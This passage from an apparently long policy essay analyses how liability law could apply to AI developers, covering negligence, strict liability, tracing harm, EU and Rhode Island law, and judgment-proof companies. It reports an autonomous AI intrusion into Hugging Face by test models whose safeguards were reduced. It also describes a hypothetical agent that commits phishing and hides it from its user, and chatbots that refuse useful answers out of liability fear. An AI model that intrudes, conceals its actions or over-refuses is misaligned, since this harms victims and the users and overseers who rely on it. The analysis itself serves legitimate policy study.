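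Weil answers that strict liability avoids the patchwork because it contains no rules of conduct that could vary from state to state. In every state, a developer must make its system safe enough to justify the damages it might have to pay. This is a good reply to the complaint about compliance. It also answers Frazier's point that norms around AI are still forming, because courts need those norms to judge reasonable care but not to apply strict liability.

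Costs could still differ a lot between states. Legislatures might disagree about who counts as a developer or which losses deserve compensation, and juries in some places award far more than in others. Because the developer sells one model nationally, the state most generous to plaintiffs could influence the product sold in every other state. Judges and juries without technical expertise would also still have to decide whether a chatbot caused a death, which may be harder than deciding whether its developer was careful. A start-up with few users would face few suits, but spending $500,000 to defend even one could put it out of business.

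### What studies of innovation have found

In theory, liability could help or hurt innovation. It makes new products more expensive to sell, but it also gives companies a reason to invent safer ones.

The earliest large study is by Viscusi and Moore, who compared big US companies in the 1980s. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that it found a strong positive correlation between spending on liability insurance and the intensity of research and development. But comparing different companies at one time can't show that liability caused the research. A company that launches many new products may do more research and also need more insurance.

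In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo instead used changes in the law that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits in some states but not others. Medical device patenting fell significantly in the states that made these changes. A likely explanation is that doctors who fear a lawsuit are more willing to buy devices that prevent injuries, so inventors have more reason to develop them.

The best evidence for Ball's side comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with jaw implants. Patients with Vitek implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for them and still had money. Women with silicone breast implants brought similar suits against silicone suppliers. Large producers of these materials then began ending sales to makers of all kinds of implants, including makers whose products had caused no trouble.

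Galasso and Luo measured the effect using US patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices, and left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures wouldn't distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell 36% relative to patenting of other devices. US companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign materials. Patenting of the polymers themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont, because the suppliers had plenty of other customers.

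In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so the figure isn't the net cost of liability.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A frontier developer sells one model to many industries, much as DuPont sold its polymers. If a small company builds a medical product on that model, hurts patients and goes bankrupt, the patients will seek compensation from the developer. A developer that earns little from medical customers may stop serving them, even if their products do more good than harm.

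Galasso and Luo's study of lawsuits against device makers themselves found a milder effect. It covers 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of suits, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to introduce a product in the category the suits involved. Other companies in that category also became less likely to apply, but the drop was smaller.

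The effect didn't spread to neighbouring categories, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies kept patenting throughout, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than the earlier ones. To check whether lawsuits caused the fall, Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices which had passed the FDA's strictest review. Suits against those devices became less common, and the results again linked litigation to fewer new products.

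This is fairly reassuring for advocates of liability, with two reservations. The companies were large, so the study can't show how a major lawsuit affects a start-up. The litigation also lasted about seven years on average, longer than ChatGPT has existed, and an AI developer might lose an entire market through a delay that a maker of hip joints can tolerate.

Vaccines are a harder case for advocates of liability. Ball says that lawsuits drove many manufacturers out of business or out of the United States. In 1986 Congress moved most claims over childhood vaccines to a no-fault compensation programme. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits the protection of manufacturers with reviving vaccine research and partly stabilizing prices. Higher demand could explain some of the revival. Galasso and Luo summarize a 2004 study in which Amy Finkelstein found that policies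 meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. The programme also continued to compensate people injured by vaccines, so its success supports finding a cheaper way to pay for harm more than it supports leaving victims with nothing.

Together, these studies show that liability can drive companies away from particular products, especially if a supplier earns little from a product and could end up paying for most of the damage. They don't support the claim that liability generally suppresses innovation.

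### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Vaccines also protect people who never bought them. A company that has to pay for all the harm its product causes, but collects only part of the benefit, may withdraw a product that is good for society. Ramakrishnan considers this the strongest reason to prefer negligence for AI, because a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it.

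He is thinking of small decisions as well as large ones. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to hurt themselves, it will make the chatbot "clam up" more often than is good for people. Anthropic also says in its published principles for its model Claude that it doesn't want "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". A developer might also avoid consumer chatbots and sell to businesses instead, whose employees are less likely to sue over a mental health crisis.

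The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that if the makers of electric motors were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. We might have fewer guided bombs, but we would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ramakrishnan agrees that strict liability for every misuse would go too far, as in the case of a model that teaches a beginner to code so well that the beginner goes on to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. But he calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "indefensible".

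An editorial in DT Next replies that other industries don't escape responsibility for their products in the name of innovation. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Even if Altman is right that the benefits are worth the harm, that isn't a reason for the people who get hurt to bear the cost.

Weil argues that the government should use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward developers for benefits to third parties. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and exempting developers from liability for harm they cause is a poorly targeted way to add to them. Shavell agrees in principle and recommends combining strict liability with subsidies.

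Suppose, with invented figures, that the dosage answers earn the developer $1 million a year, do $3 million of harm, and bring other people $10 million in benefits beyond what they pay. Society gains $8 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $2 million and stops giving the answers. A general research grant of $50 million wouldn't change that decision, because the developer would receive it either way. A payment of more than $2 million tied to these answers would, but officials would have to know what the answers were worth and repeat the exercise for thousands of other uses. The legislature would then have to agree on the benefits of AI, having already failed to agree on its risks. Under negligence, the developer would keep giving the answers if the court considered them reasonable, because it would owe no damages.

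Weil's reply therefore works for large, identifiable benefits. A government that wants more AI research on malaria can pay for it without exempting anyone from liability. The reply is much weaker for the many small choices that decide how useful a model is, as Ramakrishnan argues. Weil also has an answer for cases in which the developer can reduce the harm cheaply. If a $500,000 safety check cut the $3 million of harm to $400,000, the developer would spend $900,000 in total, keep $100,000 and go on answering.

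### Keeping the cost low for a sceptic

Most of these costs come from common injuries whose causes are disputed. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that excessive litigation is least worrying where the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as with extreme harms. They worry about it most in fields such as healthcare, where people often get hurt even though everyone has been careful, and they accept that there may be a case for limiting liability there.

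One way to act on this would be to impose strict liability only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may count as abnormally dangerous, but it is harder to classify a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. Models that find flaws can also help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would ignore that benefit.

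A statute could avoid this question by applying strict liability only to a certain type of harm, such as an incident that kills more than some number of people who weren't using the system. All 140 suits in the suicide example would then remain under ordinary negligence, as they are now, and strict liability would add almost nothing to the costs of a developer whose model was safe.

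## Harms that cannot be traced to a developer

A developer doesn't pay for harm merely because its model caused it. Someone has to notice the harm, work out which company is responsible, sue it and win. If q is the probability that all of this happens, a developer whose model does harm H expects to pay only qH. It therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)qH

where p(x) is still the probability of an accident. It now stops spending when the last dollar prevents 1/q dollars of expected harm, instead of one dollar. If one victim in five collects, it turns down any precaution that prevents less than $5 of harm for each dollar it costs.

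In the two-world example, the developer in the high-risk world buys the precaution only if q is above one in three. If q were 1 in 1,000, its expected liability without the precaution would be $100,000 a year. A developer in the low-risk world, where the risk is a thousand times smaller, would have the same expected liability if every victim could collect.

A low q also distorts the choice between precautions. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to stop its agents from deleting strangers' files, which would prevent $15 million of harm, and another $10 million to stop them from stealing identities, which would prevent $60 million. If 90% of the lost files lead to payment but only 10% of the thefts do, preventing the deletions saves the developer $13.5 million and preventing the thefts saves it $6 million, so it prevents only the deletions. The developer can also reduce what it pays by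 keeping fewer records of what its agents do, which costs almost nothing and lowers q by making every claim harder to prove.

### Multiplying damages to make up for missed cases

The standard correction in the economics of law is to divide damages by the probability that a victim collects. If one victim in five collects, each successful victim receives five times the harm, so the developer's expected payment again equals the harm. American antitrust law does something similar by tripling damages. Without a similar statute for AI, any amount above the harm would count as punitive damages, which US law strictly limits.

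A court can correct for untraced harms by dividing the award by q, the probability that a harm is traced to its developer, but only if it knows q. If q is 10% and the court assumes 50%, it doubles the award, and the developer still expects to pay only a fifth of the harm it does. If q is 50% and the court assumes 10%, the developer expects to pay five times the harm and may abandon useful products.

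Court records aren't enough to estimate q, because they contain only the claims that people brought, and someone would also have to count the harm that nobody traced. For a common crime such as online fraud, a government could get a rough figure by picking cases at random and investigating them thoroughly. That won't work for a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. Since q differs widely between deleted files and stolen identities, a single multiplier for all AI harm would charge too much for some of it and too little for the rest.

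A smaller version of the original disagreement arises here. A sceptic will tend to assume that most of the harm AI does comes to light, while a worried advocate will suspect that a lot of it goes unnoticed. They can pass a law requiring developers to pay H without resolving this, but they have to resolve it to choose a multiplier.

### How a claimant loses the trail

Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Her bank has more reason to investigate, because it may have to refund her, and is more able to, because it sees enough thefts to notice patterns. But a pattern of thefts usually reveals only a technique, which many models could have supplied. Even if the bank identified the developer, it probably couldn't recover its loss, because negligence law seldom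 covers purely financial losses.

In other cases the model is known, but a person used it to cause the harm. US courts now tend to excuse a defendant if someone else misused its product in a way it couldn't have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI developers will struggle to claim they couldn't have foreseen misuse, since many of them publicly warn about it. But developers may avoid liability even for foreseeable misuse. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought allowing such suits would be bad for society. States have differed widely in how they treat gun manufacturers, and they could do the same with AI developers.

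Another company may also stand between the developer and the victim. Businesses often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and then connect it to their own software. If the resulting system hurts someone, the developer can blame the changes and the business can blame the original model, so the victim needs evidence from both.

An attacker can also combine several models, for example using one to write convincing emails and another to sort the replies. Courts ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and each developer can answer that the attacker would have used a rival's model. In van der Merwe and colleagues' example of misuse, a criminal builds a computer worm that he couldn't have built without the developer's system. It becomes harder to prove that an attacker needed a particular developer's system as more companies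 release models of similar ability.

When several parties are responsible for a harm, the existing rule of joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party then has to recover the others' shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests applying this rule to the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it. Victims would not have to argue over each party's share, but they would still have to identify at least one of the two.

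### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a victim can have a great deal of evidence and still not know whom to sue. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could reconstruct the timeline and knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the system used. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

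Neither was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the incident mainly to a model the company used only for internal research.

OpenAI had not known at first either. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the company found out, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which revealed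 where the attack had come from. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity internally. Both accounts can be true, because the team could have noticed the activity before it knew who had been harmed.

Hugging Face's records showed what had happened, but OpenAI revealed who had done it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the FBI might or might not have found the answer from other evidence. A hospital or school would probably have learned less than Hugging Face, an AI company with unusually good technical staff. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on his own computers, no developer would have had logs to check.

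Heavier liability could make such admissions rarer. Suppose a developer pays H if it admits its role, while one that stays silent has a 20% chance of discovery. If it also pays only H when discovered, silence costs 0.2H on average, a fifth of the cost of admission. To make admission cheaper, the law would have to charge more than 5H for concealed harm. This is the 1/q multiplier again, but it applies only to companies that hid their role. An error in estimating q also matters less here, because a developer can avoid the multiplier by telling the truth. California and New York laws that require developers to report incidents could help courts decide who had concealed something.

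A claimant who can identify the developer may still lose. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (2026), notes that there were no practical obstacles to a suit, since OpenAI had identified itself and described its decision to reduce the models' safeguards, and it could afford to pay. Hugging Face would still have had to prove negligence. Its best argument would be that OpenAI was careless to reduce the safeguards, but testing a less restricted model has benefits, and Weil isn't sure that a court would call the decision unreasonable.

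He compares this with a break-in by a human employee. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by using too much force at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the high test score OpenAI had asked for, so the company would probably be liable by this standard. But the rule doesn't apply to AI systems, because the law doesn't treat them as employees.

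Extended to AI, the rule would not cover some of the cases that matter most to worried advocates. An AI system that pursued a goal its developer never intended it to acquire would resemble the bouncer who left his post. Weil thinks the developer would then probably owe nothing under this rule, which is one reason he prefers strict liability.

### Harm spread across a whole society

Weil calls himself about as optimistic as anyone about liability, but he accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it cannot cover some AI harms. His main example is election interference, which liability would not cover even if the developer publicly admitted that its model wrote the false stories.

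Part of the difficulty is practical. If ten million people each lose $20, they lose $200 million in total, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action, in which one suit covers everyone with the same complaint, can solve this if the losses are alike and easy to prove. It can't do much about election interference, because nobody can show how many votes a false story changed or put a price on the result. Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely on regulation instead, which could require developers to take precautions against election interference whether or not any voter has a claim.

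Weil's other example is about competition between developers. A leading company publishes details of its model and training methods. Companies that were behind use them to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. If one of these companies then causes an accident, the publication contributed to it, but Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the company that published the details liable.

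How much this matters depends on how well liability works against everyone else. Suppose a leading company can earn an extra $60 million by rushing a release, but rushing adds $100 million of expected harm. If the company expects to pay for all of that harm, it won't rush, however close its rivals are. If it expects to pay for only 30% of the harm (q = 30%), or $30 million, it rushes. Much of the damage from a race therefore comes from existing problems with tracing harm to developers.

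Full liability wouldn't remove the problem altogether, because it makes a company account for the harm it does to strangers but not for the profits it takes from competitors. If being first were worth $150 million, the company would rush even if it had to pay the full $100 million in liability. If most of that $150 million came from business taken from rivals, society would gain little from the rush and still suffer the harm.

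Liability also does little to reward sharing information that could make AI safer. A developer that discovers a better way to control its models pays less in damages, but gets nothing for the accidents its rivals avoid by copying the method. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research.

Some defendants are easy to identify but hard to collect from. A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment there, so Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's awards. Governments that use AI can usually claim immunity. Weil doubts that the threat of damages would influence officials even if governments waived immunity, because officials respond more to political pressure than to costs that fall on the treasury. In the model, q is close to zero in these cases even though the defendant is known.

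### Dividing the bill when nobody knows who did it

Courts have dealt before with products that couldn't be traced to a manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, two women alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. They sued a generation later and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. About 195 companies besides the five defendants had sold the drug, and the makers used an identical formula. The court voted four to three to create market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market.

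Justice Richardson, one of the three dissenters, objected that the women could collect substantial damages without proving that any defendant had probably caused their injuries. He also thought the ruling guaranteed that claimants would win on causation, because the companies were no better able to disprove it than the women were to prove it. This objection is strong for a single claimant but much weaker over many. If every maker's pills are equally dangerous, a company that sold 20% of them did about 20% of the harm, so if it pays 20% of every award, it pays for roughly the harm it did.

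AI models aren't identical in this way. Suppose that two developers each have half the market, and that the careful one's model does $10 million of harm while the careless one's does $90 million. Under market-share liability, each pays $50 million. If the careful developer eliminated its $10 million of harm, its bill would fall by only $5 million. A developer with market share s saves s dollars for each dollar of harm it prevents, so its incentive is as weak as if q were equal to s. A company with 20% of the market would again turn down any precaution that prevented less than $5 of harm per dollar spent.

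A court could try to correct this by assigning a larger share of the damages to the developer of the riskier model. It would then have to estimate how dangerous each model is, and the need for that same estimate is what makes an AI risk tax so hard to set.

The rule would also have worked badly for the attack on Hugging Face. The main intruder was a model that OpenAI had never sold, so the model had no market share. A court that divided liability by sales would have made Anthropic and Google pay part of the damages for an attack by OpenAI's models.

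A more promising version makes each defendant pay according to the probability that it caused the harm. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 people suffer the same $1 million injury, and an AI model caused 40 of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Each claimant can show only a 40% chance that the model caused their injury, so they all lose and the developer pays nothing. If the model had caused 60 of the cases, all 100 claimants would win, and the developer would pay $100 million for $60 million of harm.

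Liability in proportion to probability would make the developer pay $40 million if its model caused 40 cases and $60 million if it caused 60. Unlike market-share liability, this rule fully rewards care. A developer that prevented ten of the injuries would save $10 million, if the court's estimate reflected the improvement. Some US courts already apply a similar rule when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of survival.

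The estimate is easiest for common injuries, because researchers could compare similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, though people who turn to chatbots in a crisis may differ from those who don't. A court has no such comparison for a unique catastrophe, so it would have to choose between experts who disagree. A sceptic and a worried advocate would probably accept different experts. The rule would also add to legal costs, because people with only a 10% chance of having a valid claim would have a reason to sue.

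### Presumptions in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes causation easier to prove. It replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, while US state courts have left open whether software is one. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the definition includes cloud services, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Liability is strict, but a claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

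Suppose a small company builds a health app on a frontier developer's model, and the app tells a woman with diabetes to take the wrong dose, and she ends up in hospital. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as records and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.

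Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes whatever she couldn't prove. DataGuidance notes that, under the directive's preamble, a claimant in an AI case needn't explain how the system works to show that she faces such difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

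The directive also lets the woman sue both the frontier developer and the app company, and collect the full amount from either, if a defect in the underlying model made the app defective. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what either company owes her. If she can't find a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

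All of this does very little for a stranger who doesn't know which product harmed him, because a court can't order disclosure from a company that nobody has identified. The directive also excludes the two main examples of tracing problems. It doesn't cover the stolen bank login because that loss is purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be strictly liable for injuries to people but not for money that an agent loses. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive because only natural persons can claim, and damage to data used for professional purposes doesn't count.

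The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can escape liability, too, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models will be tempted to use this defence, since even experts don't fully understand how the models work. The directive allows member states to exclude the defence in certain cases.

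A sceptic would worry that presumptions help mistaken claimants as well as genuine ones. In the invented suicide example, courts wrongly blamed the chatbot in one suit out of twenty. If a presumption of causation raised that to one in five, 28 families would wrongly win instead of seven, and wrongful awards would rise from $70 million to $280 million a year. Developers can limit this by rebutting the presumptions, but they may find it very hard to prove that a chatbot did not contribute to a particular death.

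It is too early to measure these effects. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that, as of June 2026, only Hungary had passed the national legislation that every member state must have in place by 9 December.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Socialist members called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. That would fill a gap, because the Hugging Face intrusion came from an internal test and the product liability directive covers only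 products that a company has put on the market or into service.

### Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358

Weil helped to design Senate Bill 358, which was before Rhode Island's legislature in 2025 along with a House version. The bill is meant for cases in which an AI system misbehaves and no human is clearly at fault. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. Weil explains that under current law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to.

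The House version is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as models that others derive from them. The developer would be strictly liable if the claimant could show that:

1. she wasn't a user of the model and suffered the kind of harm that negligence law recognises;
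2. the model caused that harm;
3. a human who did what the model did would have committed a tort or a crime;
4. neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The victims in Weil's example aren't users of the agent. A human who stole their identities would have committed a crime, and the user neither wanted the theft nor had any reason to expect it. Fraud normally requires intent, and the developer might argue that software can't have any. The bill rules out that defence by having courts presume that an AI system had intent whenever they would infer it from the same behaviour in a human. The developer then has to produce evidence against the presumption.

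Developers would have two other defences against strict liability. One would apply if the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, and the other if it had failed at its task without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. A developer therefore wouldn't be strictly liable for an agent that set up an unprofitable business, but neither defence would cover an agent that stole identities.

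The bill solves the problem of fault, which Weil identified as the main difficulty in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was using its own models, so it would be strictly liable as their developer if it couldn't have anticipated the break-in. If it could have, Hugging Face would have a much stronger negligence claim. The bill would also apply whether a system was pursuing its assigned task or a goal of its own, so it covers the case that the employee rule misses.

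It helps much less with tracing. The claimant still has to prove that a particular model caused her injury, and in the phishing example the agent has concealed what it did. If even a careful user couldn't detect what it was doing, a stranger who receives one of its emails has little hope of finding out who trained it. The stolen bank login would usually fall outside the bill as well, because a criminal who asks an AI system to steal has intended the result. The victim could sue the criminal if she could find him.

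The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the House version, arguing that many products combine several models from different teams, and that a model's original developer can see and control little of what its customers do with it. That is a fair description of many products, but the bill makes the developer pay only when the customer couldn't have anticipated the conduct either. In those cases, the developer may be the only party able to make such conduct less likely, through training and testing. The objection is stronger when a product contains models from several developers and nobody can tell which one misbehaved, because the bill has no rule for dividing the damages.

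The requirement that nobody could have anticipated the conduct might also weaken the bill over time. As more people read about agents that break rules, more users could anticipate such conduct. A user who knew of a small risk and sensibly accepted it wouldn't be negligent, but his awareness might be enough to release the developer from strict liability. The victim could then again have nobody to pay her.

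A Senate committee held the bill for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from that June. A successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), addresses the problem of anticipation with a test of whether the conduct resulted from the user's negligence. It also covers AI systems of any size and lets users bring claims. But it protects developers more, because a developer that proved its system had met the human standard of care would be safe from ordinary negligence claims too, even if it had tested the system carelessly. The claimant would still have to prove which system hurt her.

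## Harms larger than the developer can pay

A claimant who proves which system hurt her can still collect only what its developer and the developer's insurers have. A company is judgment-proof if a court award exceeds its assets and insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such a company cannot fully compensate its victims and also has too little reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused $30,000 of harm, so liability gives him no additional reason to avoid the larger accident.

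Suppose a developer has assets A and no insurance. It chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets. As long as H is below A, this is the standard model. Once H exceeds A, the developer minimises x + p(x)A, and H no longer matters. Its expected liability still rises with the probability of a disaster but not with the size of one.

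Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to society (0.05% of $1 trillion) but only $25 million to the developer (0.05% of $50 billion), so the developer skips it. The table shows what happens with other figures.

| Harm | Yearly probability | Precaution's worth to society | Precaution's worth to the developer |
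|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $25 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $500 million | $25 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | $50 billion | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $5 billion | $250 million |

If the harm is $1 trillion, society benefits on net from the precaution when the yearly probability of the harm exceeds 0.02%, but the developer pays for the precaution only when that probability exceeds 0.4%.

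The developer has even less reason to limit the damage from a disaster. Suppose a shutdown system costing $1 million a year would limit the harm to $100 billion instead of $1 trillion. It would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. The developer may even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. A design with a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm has an expected liability of $500 million. One with a 0.5% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm has an expected liability of only $250 million, although its expected harm is ten times greater.

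Judgment-proof companies also take on too many risky projects. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The AI developer in the example expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for a model that does $1 billion of expected harm, so it would release the model for a profit of $60 million.

This problem need not bother a sceptic, who thinks such disasters hardly ever happen, but it matters a great deal to a worried advocate, who accepted liability because payments were supposed to grow with the danger.

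Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. If the court treats the $100 million precaution as reasonable care, buying it saves the developer $50 million a year, compared with $25 million under strict liability, but that is still less than the precaution costs. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer had at least $100 billion in assets under negligence, or $200 billion under strict liability.

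Shavell's ranking is based on the assumption that care costs effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money. In this example, spending $100 million out of $50 billion on care barely changes either threshold, so negligence keeps its advantage as long as the court knows which precautions to require.

### Bankruptcy, collapse and extinction

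On AXRP, Weil described several kinds of harm for which nobody could collect damages in practice. One is a disaster that leaves the courts working but bankrupts the company. His example is an AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the award would be $1 trillion. Another is a disaster that stops the legal system from functioning, so nobody could make the developer pay even if it still had money. The last is human extinction.

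The formula with min(H, A) describes only the bankruptcy case. If the courts have collapsed or everyone is dead, the developer pays nothing, so a higher chance of such a disaster doesn't increase the damages it expects to pay, even if the chance of extinction rises from 0.1% to 10%.

Suppose the 0.1% chance of disaster in the example consists of a 0.06% chance of a disaster that bankrupts the developer, a 0.03% chance of one that closes the courts and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The precaution halves all of these. It now saves the developer only $15 million a year, because damages are payable in only 60% of the disasters. Extra insurance would raise that figure by making more money available after a bankrupting disaster, but it would not make damages payable in the other 40%.

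### Why market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect

Investors value the largest frontier developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, but such a company might be able to pay only $50 billion after a disaster, because most of its market value is investors' guess about its future profits. Those profits could disappear within days if governments banned the company's models and its customers left. Shareholders don't owe anything beyond what they have invested, and lenders that hold the company's data centres as security can claim them before the victims do.

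Suppose investors value a developer at $500 billion, of which $50 billion is cash and equipment and $450 billion is expected profit. A trillion-dollar disaster wipes out the expected profit, and the victims share the $50 billion, or five cents for each dollar they lost.

The owners, however, lose all $500 billion. They would lose $450 billion of it even if nobody sued, which makes the precaution worth $225 million a year to them, so they buy it. This is some comfort to a worried advocate, although liability adds only $25 million a year to the owners' incentive.

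It also applies only to companies with a lot to lose. A developer that is running out of money may have very little to lose. And some harms are too large for even the $500 billion company to pay for. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, halving its probability would be worth $50 billion a year to society, but the owners would refuse to pay $300 million for that reduction.

A large company can also reduce what its victims can collect by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell proposes extending liability to others who have money and can control the injurer, such as a parent company.

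### Making someone richer liable

In *Liability regimes for AI*, Erdil (2024) offers a way to decide how far liability should extend. He starts with a school shooting for which the law could hold the shooter, the gun shop or the manufacturer liable. If they could all pay the damages and easily make contracts with each other, the law's choice among them would matter little for safety. A liable shop would charge risky customers more or insist on precautions, and customers would pay for the same precautions themselves if they were the ones liable. Economists call this Coasean bargaining.

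A shooter can't pay for a dozen deaths, so the threat of damages barely affects him. If the gun shop is liable instead, it has a reason to be careful about whom it sells to. Erdil similarly argues that if people mostly use AI to do minor harm, the law should make them pay and spare the companies. The case for making developers liable depends on users being able to do far more harm than they could pay for. *Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI* also proposes that the person who does the damage pay for small harms, and that the seller bear most of whatever exceeds that person's wealth.

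The same reasoning can extend liability beyond the developer. Some of the technology companies that fund frontier developers and rent them computing power are worth trillions of dollars. If such an investor had to pay the full $1 trillion in the example, the precaution would save it $500 million a year, and it could refuse to fund a developer that didn't take it.

Rich investors might also stop funding AI, just as DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Developers would then raise money from people with less to lose. Erdil's reasoning also works poorly for a developer that gives its model away, because such a developer can't choose its users or charge them for the risk. No company could pay for $100 trillion of harm.

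### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would increase what victims can collect, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. In the example, $1 trillion of cover would cost $1 billion a year at a fair price, while the developer expects to pay only $50 million a year without it. The other $950 million would cover losses that the developer would otherwise never have to pay for. A legislature that wants developers to carry this much insurance therefore has to make it compulsory.

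Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can restore the full incentive if insurers can see how careful the developer is. An insurer would charge $500 million a year instead of $1 billion if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would spend $100 million on it. Because the developer pays the premium every year, before any disaster, it also has to consider the full expected harm when it decides whether to run the model at all.

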